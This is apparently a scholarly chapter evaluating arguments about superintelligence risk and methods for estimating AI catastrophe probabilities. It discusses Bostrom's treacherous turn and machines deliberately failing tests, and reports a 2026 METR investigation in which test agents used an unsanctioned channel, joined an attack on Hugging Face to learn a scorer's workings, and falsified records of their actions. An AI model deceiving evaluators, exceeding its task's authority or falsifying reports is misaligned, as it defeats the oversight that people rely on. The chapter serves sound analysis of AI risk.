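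Chalmers answers much of Pigliucci's criticism in the published paper. He gives reasons for each premise, as Pigliucci demanded, and rejects extrapolation from hardware because he thinks software is the main obstacle. He also points out that his conclusion would be nearly trivial if anything that prevented superintelligence counted as a defeater, but that he defines the term more narrowly. If machines simply couldn't design better machines, for example, his argument would be wrong, because that inability wouldn't count as a defeater.

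Pigliucci's last complaint still has some force when it comes to shortages of resources. Chalmers concedes in a footnote that the line between lacking a capacity and lacking the conditions to use it is blurry, and that a shortage of resources could fall on either side. If AI systems stopped improving because there wasn't enough electricity, Chalmers could call this a defeater and say that his conclusion was still true. That wouldn't help a government that wanted to know whether to expect superintelligence.

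In his symposium paper, *Singularity and Inevitable Doom*, the philosopher Jesse Prinz objects that the argument proves "both too much and too little". He argues that if superintelligence is likely, it has probably arisen already, and superintelligent beings would run many simulations of worlds like ours. Most beings like us would then be simulated, so we probably are too. Prinz expects our creators to destroy us before we can build anything that threatens them.

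Chalmers replies that the creators would probably leave most of their simulations running unobserved and collect the statistics at the end, much as scientists do now. They might also have ways to keep simulated beings from escaping, and so have no reason to destroy them. Moreover, being destroyed by one's creators is a catastrophe, which already counts as a defeater. Even if Prinz's prediction were right, it would therefore not refute the conclusion. It would only show that a conclusion that holds "absent defeaters" offers people little comfort or guidance.

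### Thorstad's case against explosive growth

David Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, gave the proportionality thesis the attention that Chalmers had found lacking. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. But he denies that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude above ours. He argues that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence.

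He finds the Turing example inadequate for two reasons. It comes from the very beginning of computing, when there were still easy discoveries to make, so it is weak evidence about the hundredth generation of machines. Using it also confuses intelligence with skill in design. Some of Turing's contemporaries may well have been more intelligent than he was, but they didn't design computers.

Thorstad also gives reasons to expect growth to slow, one of which is that good ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Semiconductor research became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, but Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, continued because companies put vastly more people and money into the research.

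The chip example supports both sides. Each advance required more effort than the last, as Thorstad says, but the effort grew enough to keep progress going for more than forty years. Human researchers are slow to train, whereas a company can run more copies of an AI researcher as soon as it has the computers. Thorstad replies that the problems are difficult whoever works on them. This is true, and it means the effort has to keep growing, but it doesn't show that the effort can't.

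He also argues that large increases in computing power have produced only modest improvements in performance. Researchers found that exponential growth in computing power brought roughly linear gains in chess and Go ratings and in tasks such as weather prediction. But the ratings are weaker evidence than they look, because every extra 400 points on chess's Elo scale multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in odds. As Hutter's chess example showed, whether growth looks explosive can depend on the scale. This objection doesn't obviously apply to weather prediction.

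His warning about trends is more persuasive. A famous model of 1960 projected the growth of the world's population forward and arrived at an infinite population in 2026. Growth that accelerates for a while often levels off when it meets some limit, and Thorstad lists several that apply to AI, including energy, the cost of factories and the size of atoms. He thinks that Bostrom made a similar mistake in *Superintelligence*. Bostrom expressed the growth of machine intelligence as a fraction:

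rate of improvement = design effort ÷ difficulty of improvement

If more intelligent machines put more effort into improving AI and also find it easier to improve, their intelligence can become infinite in a finite time. To support the assumption that improvement gets easier, Bostrom supposed that AI had doubled in capacity every eighteen months with roughly constant effort. But that doubling rate describes transistor counts, which don't measure intelligence, and the effort had grown enormously.

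But Thorstad argues against a more extreme claim than the one Chalmers defends. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, Thorstad notes, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, which he considers too slow to count as an explosion on most accounts. Chalmers asked only for "decades", so twenty years would be fast enough for him. Thorstad makes a strong case against confidence in a sudden explosion, but a much weaker one against superintelligence within a century or two. Even if he is right about explosions, machines could still come to surpass us by a great deal.

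### AI systems in AI research

Chalmers and Thorstad had to argue from other fields because no AI system could do much AI research when they wrote. By 2026 there was some direct evidence. In September, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an index of how much of its own AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August.

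This is a rapid change, but Anthropic measured itself and used its own models to make the ratings. The index also measures who does the work rather than how fast it is done, and Anthropic found no sustained doubling of pace.

These findings are compatible, and one of Thorstad's points about bottlenecks helps to explain why. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process is only ten times as fast. Suppose, very roughly, that the work Claude leads used to take 26% of the total research time and now takes none. The other 74% would remain, so research would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because people have to supervise and correct it. To double the pace, AI would have to eliminate half of the total time. The lack of a doubling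 is therefore weak evidence against an explosion later, when AI might do nearly everything.

An intelligence explosion also requires AI to speed up research enough that each improvement takes less time than the last. Cunningham and co-authors discussed this kind of feedback loop in September 2026. Suppose, for example, that AI does all the research, the first improvement takes a year, and each improvement needs 20% more work than the last. If each improvement makes the AI researchers 30% more productive, the time between improvements shrinks, and the twenty-first takes about ten weeks. If the gain is only 10%, the twenty-first takes nearly six years. AI does all the research in both cases, so an assessor could not tell which was happening even from an index that reached 100%.

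## Tracing what the technology would do

If somebody built the technology, the effects would depend on what it could do, but also on who controlled it, what they wanted and how other people responded. Writers often describe the technology's abilities and leave readers to infer the rest. The best-known argument that superintelligence would be dangerous is worth examining because its defenders have stated most of its premises and its critics have spent years looking for the unstated ones.

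### The argument in numbered premises

The argument comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The legal scholar Danaher reconstructs it in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015) from three premises, lines 1 to 3 below. Line 4 is a remark Bostrom adds when he draws his conclusion.

1. The first superintelligence could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, enough to shape the future as it liked.
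2. It could have almost any final goal.
3. Whatever its final goal, it would probably have reason to acquire as many resources as it could.
4. Human beings consist of useful resources and depend on many more.
5. So humanity could easily become extinct.

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. The usual example is a machine whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Such a machine could harm people without being hostile to them, because it could use their atoms to make paperclips.

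Line 2 is the "orthogonality thesis". In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) holds that a machine at almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. "Intelligence" here means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He allows for a few exceptions. For instance, a very simple machine might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent machine that wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom claims only that the combinations are logically possible, not that they are equally likely or that designers could easily give a machine the goal they intended.

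Line 3 applies the "instrumental convergence thesis", according to which some means are useful for a wide range of goals and situations. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips will probably make more of them if it is still running next year and still has that goal. It therefore has a reason to keep itself running and to prevent changes to its goal, even if nobody designed it to do either. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage 2015), a review of Bostrom's book, lists the other means as better thinking, better technology and more resources.

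But a reason can be weak. Money is useful for almost any human goal, yet few people rob banks, because they care about other things and might get caught. Some goals provide no reason to survive. A machine whose only goal is to answer one question correctly by noon gains nothing by surviving until the evening. Bostrom also describes cases in which a machine would have reason to change its own final goal, for example so that others could trust its promises.

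Line 1 matters because a machine with terrible goals and little power might be only a nuisance. This premise depends heavily on a fast intelligence explosion. Brundage reports that the economist Robin Hanson doubts there would be one. Hanson thinks intelligence consists of many good mental modules, so it can't be improved in any one place, and no single project could plausibly pull far ahead of the rest of the world. If he is right, the first superintelligence would have rivals and might have to bargain with them. That wouldn't necessarily make people safe, since several machines could leave humans powerless even if none could do it alone. But a defender of the argument who relies on this possibility has to explain how people would fare among competing machines.

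### From "could" to "easily"

Line 2 is about what is possible, and line 5 is about what we should expect. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that this switch makes hostile AI seem more likely than the arguments show. A printer can print any sequence of letters, and almost all possible sequences are gibberish, but a book from a shop is very unlikely to be gibberish because an author chose the letters. AI developers also try to choose what their systems will do. The argument therefore needs another premise:

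2a. The developers of the first superintelligence would probably fail to give it a goal that was safe for a superintelligence to pursue.

Bostrom's reasons for believing this are separate from the orthogonality thesis. He thinks it would be easier to build a machine that counts grains of sand than one with human values. A programmer who wanted a machine to promote happiness would have to define happiness in terms of mathematical operations and memory addresses. A definition that was nearly right might still lead to disaster. Brundage repeats an example from Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom's colleague, in which a machine told to keep people "safe and happy" seals them in concrete coffins on heroin drips.

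Developers no longer have to write such definitions, because they can train a system on examples. Today's systems would recognize the coffins as a misreading of the instruction. This somewhat weakens the case for 2a, though a system could understand people without caring about them.

Line 3 also wouldn't apply to a superintelligence without final goals of its own, perhaps one that only answered questions when somebody asked.

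### Whether "intelligence" changes its meaning

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think the argument that AI poses an existential risk works only if "intelligence" changes its meaning partway through. They reduce the argument to two premises: (1) superintelligence is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and (2) any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They accept both, but for different senses of "intelligence". They find the first plausible for general intelligence, the kind people have, which includes the ability to ask whether a task is worth doing, and the second plausible for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a goal someone else has set.

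A defender who means general intelligence throughout has to explain why the machine wouldn't reconsider a bizarre goal, as a person brought up to count grains of sand could. If the defender means instrumental intelligence throughout, it is hard to see where the danger comes from. A chess program can play far better than any human and still have no information about the world beyond the board.

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro imagined a chess computer that becomes dangerous when it realizes that more computing power, or the death of its opponents, would help it win. To realize this, the computer has to think about more than the game, and Müller and Cannon ask why its thinking would stop there. They imagine a hugely improved Go program that can think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but can't think "Some things are more important than me winning at Go", and they find this limit arbitrary.

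Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, replies that the orthogonality thesis doesn't require the machine to be ignorant of morality or unable to reflect on its goals. It might understand that its goal is immoral and still see nothing to gain by changing it. Dung compares this to wanting your football team to win. If you came to want something else, you might join the other side, and your team would be less likely to win. Changing your goal would therefore be a mistake by the standard of the goal you have now. The same reasoning applies to a machine that wants only to win at Go.

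This largely answers the charge of ambiguity, because "intelligence" can now mean general intelligence in both premises. But it adds the premise that a machine could understand a moral reason and remain unmoved by it. Müller and Cannon think this repair needs much more defence. Some philosophers, including Kant, have held that anyone who really knows that an action is right has some motive to do it.

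Bostrom answers that even if full moral understanding always motivated those who had it to act morally, a machine could be superb at planning and lack whatever faculty that understanding requires. This is coherent, but a superintelligence is presumably supposed to surpass us at ethics too, so he would have to make ethics an exception or stop calling the machine a superintelligence. Under either description, a machine that was far better than people at science, strategy and persuasion but hopeless at ethics would be dangerous.

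Müller and Cannon's best evidence is that people revise their goals on moral grounds. Dung accepts that intelligence and moral insight seem to go together in people, and cites Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported the Nazis. But people begin with many concerns, including concern for others, and someone who gives up one goal can usually point to another that mattered more. The human evidence is therefore a poor guide to a machine that began with a single goal. If Dung's reasoning is right, a superintelligence would have as much reason to keep good goals as bad ones. Its first goals would therefore be extremely important, but Dung's defence doesn't show what they would be.

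### Petersen's case for an ethical superintelligence

Dung's football example assumes that the machine already knows its goals. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues that such a machine would probably have to work out its goals, and that doing so might make it ethical.

Even "make as many paperclips as possible" is a vague goal. It leaves open whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that nobody can use because the machine has turned all the paper and people into clips. Programmers couldn't answer every such question in advance, so the machine would have to learn what its goal was. It would have no deeper goal to check its answers against, so Petersen thinks it would look for the interpretation that made its beliefs and aims most coherent.

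The machine's aims would also have to be coherent over time, so it would have to treat its future selves as partners in one project. Software can copy and rewrite itself, so there would be no sharp line between a future self and a descendant. Nor would there be one between its past selves and the people who designed it. The machine would therefore take into account why its designers wanted paperclips. The designers' aims are connected to other people's in much the same way, so it would end up trying to reconcile everyone's aims. Petersen thinks this is plausibly what ethical reasoning is.

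The weakest step is from knowing the designers' purpose to sharing it. People know that natural selection shaped them to reproduce, and many use contraception without any sense of incoherence. A machine might likewise know exactly why somebody wanted paperclips without adopting that purpose. Petersen himself mentions Allan Gibbard's objection to a related argument, that a perfectly coherent Caligula could want as much suffering as possible. He also makes an exception for simple goals, because if programmers could specify a paperclip's alloy, shape and size exactly, the machine would have nothing to learn about its goal.

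Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at about 30% and still advises great caution. Even if he is wrong about ethics, he has found a gap in Dung's defence, because a machine that is unsure of its goal has much less reason to protect its current guess about what that goal is.

### Machines that might hide their aims

Bostrom argues that testing a machine before release may not show whether it is safe. Developers could keep it in an isolated environment, watch it for a long time and release it only if it seemed harmless. But a hostile machine, he argues, would behave well during the test in order to get out, and would reveal its aims only when nobody could stop it. He calls this a "treacherous turn".

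Danaher compares this answer to sceptical theism, a position in the philosophy of religion. Critics of theism argue that some suffering, such as that of a deer that burns to death unseen in a forest fire, seems to serve no purpose. They conclude that it probably has no purpose and that a good and all-powerful God therefore probably doesn't exist. Sceptical theists reply that the suffering may serve some good beyond our understanding, so the fact that it seems pointless is no evidence that it is. Their opponents object that such scepticism is hard to limit to this argument, because someone who found a dying child tied to a tree would also have no idea whether a rescue might prevent a greater good.

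Bostrom likewise denies that we can infer how a machine is from how it seems. He adds that a machine might hide its abilities by deliberately failing tests. If so, Danaher remarks, a self-driving car of that period might already have been dangerously intelligent and waiting to act. Danaher sees two possible conclusions and doesn't choose between them. Either Bostrom's worry leads to absurdity and people should go on relying on careful tests, or Bostrom is right and people should be far more afraid than he is and shut down AI research now.

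Danaher offers the start of a good reply by pointing out that a superintelligence, unlike God, wouldn't have created everything we observe. We would see it only in a contrived test, which is weak evidence of its aims. A defender of Bostrom can add that people don't think it absurd to discount a job interview for the same reason, since the candidate knows what the interviewer wants to see.

How much to discount a test depends on how often hostile machines would pass it. Suppose, for illustration, that before the test we estimate a 20% chance that a machine is hostile, and that a safe machine passes 99% of the time.

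| Chance that a hostile machine passes | Chance that a machine is hostile, given that it passed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.5% |
| 60% | 13% |
| 99% | 20% |

Danaher's worry applies to the last row, where passing isn't evidence either way. The estimate stays at 20%, and people have to look for other evidence, such as how developers trained the machine or what they can discover about its internal workings. (Bostrom suspects that a clever enough machine could disguise those too.) Someone can therefore accept that a treacherous turn is possible without having to support shutting down all research. They don't have to suspect the self-driving car either, since people had plenty of other evidence that it couldn't plot against them.

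Someone who believes the last row must also accept that failure isn't evidence of hostility, since hostile and safe machines fail equally often in that row. Misbehaviour is informative only in machines that are not yet good at hiding it, which probably include the ones we have now.

### What observed behaviour adds

When Bostrom wrote, he could support these claims only by argument. In 2025 and 2026, researchers reported that AI agents sometimes exceeded their authority, at first mostly in staged tests and later in real computer systems. The most useful of these reports here is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), because it deals with motive. In it, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the attack on Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents carried out in July 2026 during a hacking test.

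Some of the test's tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents with these tasks looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents found an unsanctioned way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked rather than to steal the answers.

This is a modest motive, but it bears directly on line 3. The agents' task didn't include breaking into another company. They went after information and access because both were useful for getting a passing score, much as Omohundro's chess computer went after computing power.

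The report also bears on Müller and Cannon's objection. METR found that agents joined the attack even though they recognized it was outside their assigned tasks, so they could evidently look beyond the task and notice a limit without respecting it. But readers who discussed *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong pointed to one agent that judged the attack malicious and refused to take part, which suggests that reflection may sometimes make a difference.

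Some agents tried to falsify records of their actions because they wrongly believed the scorer would check the records. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. A machine that hides what it is doing is therefore more than the "merely possible" scenario that Danaher worried about. The investigators caught these agents, but they don't know how many others they missed.

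None of this settles what a superintelligence would do. Wanting to pass a test is very different from wanting to control the future, and these agents had nothing like a decisive advantage. It is also unclear why they behaved as they did. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to find out whether such misbehaviour comes from particular training runs. If training happened to reward cheating, the agents may have learned a habit that better training could remove, and the instrumental convergence thesis would then explain less of their behaviour than it seems to.

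The computer scientist Newport argues in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm* that the incident was negligence. He says OpenAI took a fairly common technology, added dangerous features, removed restrictions and released it into a poorly secured environment, which he compares to sending experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway. This may well explain how the agents got out, but not why they tried to.

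The incident is some evidence for line 3, at least for current systems with narrow goals. It also makes 2a a little more plausible, since OpenAI presumably didn't want its agents to attack anyone. It provides hardly any evidence for line 1.

### Finding the missing premises

A reader can check an argument about any technology by accepting every stated premise and then trying to describe a believable world in which the conclusion is still false. Whatever prevents the conclusion in that world points to a premise the author left out. For example, a reader could use this check on the claim that if brain–computer interfaces could read thoughts, employees would have no private thoughts at work.

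| The interface can read thoughts, but… | Missing premise |
|---|---|
| it needs hours of willing practice from each wearer | It works on people who don't cooperate |
| the law forbids employers to require it | Employers would be free to require it |
| employers learn little that helps them | Employers would want to use it |
| wearers learn to think about something else | People couldn't easily defeat it |

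An assessor can add these premises to the argument and repeat the check. The assessor can also use each premise to decide which expert to ask. An engineer may know whether the interface would work only if users practised willingly, but a labour lawyer is more likely to know what employers could require.

The next step is to check the verbs, because if a necessary premise is only that something could happen, the conclusion can't be that it will. This check reveals the gap between line 2 and line 5 of Bostrom's argument.

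The search for exceptions could go on indefinitely, because someone can always imagine another one, such as an asteroid destroying the office before the employer switches the interface on. It is reasonable to stop when the remaining exceptions are too far-fetched to affect anyone's decision.

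## Estimating how likely it is

Once the premises of an argument are explicit, an assessor can ask how likely they are to be true. Insurers estimate the chance of a house fire by counting past fires, but a technology that doesn't exist yet, such as superintelligence, has no past cases to count. Assessors have instead asked experts, split the question into smaller ones, and tried to allow for mistakes in their own arguments. Some think nobody should give a number at all.

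### Asking experts

Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reports a survey they ran in 2012 and 2013. They invited 549 people from four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence, members of the Greek association for AI, and the 100 most cited authors in AI. Of those invited, 170 (31%) replied.

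Müller and Bostrom expected some people to object to the phrase "human-level intelligence", so they asked about a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They told respondents to assume that science would continue without major negative disruption, and asked them by what year there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that such a machine would exist. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075.

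They also asked what would happen once such a machine existed. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years, and a 75% chance within thirty. On average, respondents gave a 31% chance that the long-run effect on humanity would be bad or extremely bad. This figure assumes that somebody builds the machine, so it is not an estimate of the overall chance of disaster.

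The answers show what these people believed, and Müller and Bostrom say that they wanted to gauge opinion rather than obtain well-founded predictions. The results also depend on who replied. Of the 170 responses, 72 came from participants in the conferences on general AI, who were already committed to pursuing it. Their median estimate of the chance of superintelligence within thirty years of the first machine was 90%, compared with 50% among the most cited authors. They also put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 24% on average, compared with 8% among the most cited authors. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus refused to take part because he thought the questionnaire was biased. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers, too few to show what the rest thought.

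The choice of average matters too. The median year for a 50% chance was 2040, but the mean was 2081 because a few people gave very late dates. The averages also leave out people who ticked "never", as 28 did for the 90% question. Counting "never" as later than any date would probably have moved the median for a 90% chance beyond 2075.

No such machine had been built by the end of 2022. This is hardly evidence against the respondents' 10% estimate, since an event with that probability usually doesn't happen.

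### How wording and conditions change the answer

In 2006, the organizers of a conference at Dartmouth College asked 123 participants when machines would be able to simulate learning and "every other aspect of human intelligence". According to Müller and Bostrom, 41% said more than fifty years and another 41% said never. In their own survey, Müller and Bostrom asked when there would be a 50% chance of machines that could do most jobs, and only 4% answered "never". Simulating every aspect of intelligence is much harder than doing most jobs, but the wording may not explain the whole difference, because different people answered the two surveys.

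A larger survey shows the effect of wording more clearly. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, and Grace and colleagues published the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance that every occupation would be fully automatable only by 2116. The 69-year gap is hard to justify, because occupations consist of tasks and a machine that could do every task could presumably do every occupation.

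Conditions can have a similar effect. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in April and May of that year. A system counted as AGI only if it was better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. The median arrival year, assuming AGI arrived by then, was 2050.

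A headline might give 2050 as the date by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. But half of 80% is 40%, so these answers imply a chance of roughly 40% by 2050. To reach 50%, we have to go further along the forecast, to the date by which 50/80, or 62.5%, of the arrivals before 2100 would have happened. The institute's answers don't tell us that date, but it must be later than 2050. (This treats the two medians as one person's opinion, which is only approximately right.)

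### The record of earlier predictions

Expert opinion would deserve more trust if experts had been right before. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and found that forecasters most often expected it 15 to 25 years ahead. Müller and Bostrom cite later work by Armstrong, Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and comment that such predictions are often inaccurate and tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, whenever they are made. The median estimate in Müller and Bostrom's own survey was 2040, then about 27 years away.

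This pattern is suspicious because, if forecasters in 1970 and 1990 had both been tracking real progress towards the same event, those in 1990 should have predicted a shorter wait. Twenty-five years is also a convenient answer, since it is soon enough to interest people but far enough away that few will remember the prediction.

The record shows that people who gave dates for human-level AI had little idea when it would arrive, and people who said it was centuries away may have had no better idea. It doesn't show that human-level AI is far away. The clustering may also be weakening. The 2047 date in the AI Impacts survey was 13 years earlier than the date in a similar survey a year before. The researchers had seen ChatGPT and its successors in the meantime, so they may have been responding sensibly to evidence. Even so, people should not base a plan that takes decades on a forecast that can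 move by 13 years in one year.

### Carlsmith's chain of premises

Splitting a forecast into steps makes it easier to see where people disagree. Carlsmith (2021) did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* for the possibility that AI systems would permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He was concerned with systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that give people power, such as science or persuasion. These systems also make plans and understand what they could gain from power.

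Carlsmith estimated the probability of each premise, assuming all the earlier ones were true. The last column adds ten percentage points to each estimate, capped at 100%.

| By 2070… | Carlsmith in 2021 | Ten points higher |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 75% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 50% |
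| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 75% |
| This leaves nearly all of humanity permanently powerless | 40% | 50% |
| That is an existential catastrophe, a drastic loss of humanity's potential | 95% | 100% |
| **All six** | **about 5%** | **about 13%** |

Few people could explain why the third premise should get 40% rather than 50%, yet small increases like this across the premises together multiply the result by about two and a half. Subtracting ten points from each of Carlsmith's figures instead gives about 1.6%. His own low and high guesses produced totals from about 1% to about 40%, and he called his estimate "highly-unstable". In May 2022 he added that his estimate had risen above 10%.

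The chain is more useful for finding out which disagreements matter. If someone raises the probability of the first premise from 65% to 95% and leaves the other figures unchanged, the total rises only to about 7.5%. To reach a much higher total, they also have to think that the systems are harder to make safe or that people are less likely to recover from the damage. News that AI is improving quickly is directly relevant to the first premise but doesn't settle the others.

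### Whether long chains give answers that are too low

People rarely feel comfortable giving a premise a probability above 90%. Multiplying six premises at 90% each gives 53%, and multiplying 20 gives 12%. Carlsmith notes that an author could therefore make almost any conclusion look unlikely by dividing the argument into enough steps.

One danger is that people may fail to imagine the earlier premises being true. To judge the probability of the fifth premise properly, a reader has to picture a world in which AI systems have already done over a trillion dollars of damage and attempts to prevent this have failed. A reader who pictures today's world instead will probably estimate too low a probability. The other danger is that the conclusion could be true even if a premise were false. For example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith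 thought such cases might add a percentage point or two.

He tried to check for bias by restating the argument with only three premises. He gave them 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. This is weak confirmation, since he was already used to thinking in terms of six premises and was trying to keep his figures consistent. A better check would be to ask different people to estimate the short and long versions and compare their totals.

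Shorter chains aren't always better, because someone who estimates the conclusion directly can forget how many separate things have to happen. Carlsmith points out that some events do require many conditions. A critic who rejects a low total should point to a premise whose figure is too low, or to a route to the conclusion that the chain leaves out, and not merely to the chain's length.

### Counting the ways to survive

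Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, approach the same question from the other side. They ask how humanity might survive and describe four possibilities:

- Scientific obstacles prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- People ban the research that would make it extremely powerful.
- Extremely powerful AI systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
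- People can reliably detect and disable any systems that have the goal of destroying humanity.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four possibilities fail. Cappelen and colleagues therefore multiply the chance that each fails, assuming the earlier ones have failed. If each has a 50% chance of succeeding, the chance of destruction is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%. An optimist who gives each a 90% chance of success gets 0.01%. A pessimist who gives each a 10% chance gets about 66%, which is 6,561 times the optimist's figure.

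Cappelen and colleagues think the optimist's figures are too confident, because each way of surviving faces serious difficulties. A ban, for example, would need worldwide agreement, even though every country and company would have an interest in continuing. They conclude that the chance of destruction is at least 5%. Someone who gives an 80% chance that either scientific obstacles or a ban will prevent destruction must also give a 75% chance that, if both fail, one of the other two possibilities will work, to keep the overall risk down to 5%.

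In a commentary, Vredenburgh describes the method as assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then asking what would save us. This is a useful challenge to people who reject every story of disaster as speculative, because they are usually relying on a story of survival. But the starting assumption can't be evidence, so someone who gets a much higher probability of disaster by starting from disaster than by starting from survival should distrust both answers.

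Assigning 50% to each possibility also needs a reason. If the figure only expresses ignorance, someone equally ignorant could give 50% to destruction as a whole, or divide 100% equally among destruction and the four ways to survive, which gives destruction 20%. The same ignorance can therefore lead to three different estimates, depending on how we list the possibilities. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) adds that we may not know all the possibilities, and that this uncertainty affects any such estimate.

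Dung makes a similar point about the survival stories. Many superhuman AI systems might exist with goals that conflict with ours, and each might be unable to take over because the others would stop it. Humanity could then survive without a plateau in AI, safe goals or much human oversight. An assessor who overlooks this possibility will overestimate the danger. Adding a fifth category for "anything else" doesn't help much, because nobody can estimate the probability of stories they haven't thought of.

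Dung concludes that arguments like Carlsmith's give a lower bound on the probability of catastrophe, because they leave out some ways for it to happen, while survival stories give an upper bound. He suggests using both methods. If the lower bound is higher than the upper bound, at least one estimate must be wrong.

This is a good test, but the bounds are only as reliable as the figures behind them. If Carlsmith's 40% for the third premise should have been 4%, his total may be too high even though he left out some routes to catastrophe. The test also requires both methods to estimate the same thing, and so far they don't. Carlsmith's estimate runs to 2070, whereas Cappelen and colleagues consider a few thousand years, as they stress again in their reply to critics. Someone could consistently put the chance of catastrophe at 5% by 2070 and 50% by the year 5000.

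### A tree without probabilities

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) uses a fault tree, a diagram that engineers also use to study accidents at nuclear power plants. The accident goes at the top, and the events and conditions that could lead to it go below. An AND gate connects conditions that must all hold, and an OR gate connects alternatives, any of which would be enough.

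Near the top of their tree, the catastrophe requires six conditions. AI must be able to improve itself into a superintelligence, and somebody must build the first system that does so. Attempts to contain the system must fail, as must human attempts to make its goals safe. The system must also not make its own goals safe, and nothing must deter it from acting on unsafe ones. Preventing any one of these conditions would prevent the catastrophe, so the tree helps people look for places to intervene.

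OR gates show that an outcome can be much more likely than any single route to it, which a single chain tends to hide. Suppose ten projects each have an independent 5% chance of building the first self-improving system. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. An assessor who considered only the best-known project would estimate the chance at 5%.

Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities, because many were highly uncertain and estimating them rigorously would have needed much more research. Readers can't use their tree to judge how worried to be, but even people who disagree about every probability can use it to check whether they have left something out.

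The three works also differ in what they count as a catastrophe, which makes it risky to compare their results.

| Work | What counts | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Permanent, unintended loss of power by nearly all humans, if this drastically reduces humanity's potential | To 2070 | About 5%, later above 10% |
| Cappelen and colleagues | Extinction, near-extinction or loss of personal autonomy, but not mere loss of political control | A few thousand years | 0.01% to 66% in their main examples |
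| Barrett and Baum | A major global catastrophe, with mere loss of control not counting as one | Long term | No probability |

### Allowing for a flawed argument

Every estimate so far assumes that the argument behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how badly this assumption can mislead people when the estimate is very low. Suppose that a safety report puts the chance that an experiment will destroy the Earth at one in a billion. What the report really gives us is the chance of disaster if its argument is sound. The chance we want is:

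P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Here X is the disaster, A means that the argument is sound, and P(X|A) is the probability of X given A. Suppose that there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the argument contains a serious flaw, and a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster if it does. The sum is then:

P(X) = 10^−9 × 0.999 + 10^−3 × 10^−3 ≈ 10^−6

The resulting probability is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so making the report's calculation more precise would barely change it.

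A 1-in-1,000 chance of a flaw isn't especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers don't need retracting. Physicists make serious mistakes too. In 1954, the designers of an American nuclear bomb expected an explosion of four to eight megatons and got fifteen, because they had neglected the contribution of one type of lithium.

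The paper's main example is the safety of particle accelerators. Before one began operating at Brookhaven in the United States, physicists argued that the risk of it turning the Earth into an exotic form of matter was below two in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps. Even if each had only a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far higher than the risk they were estimating.

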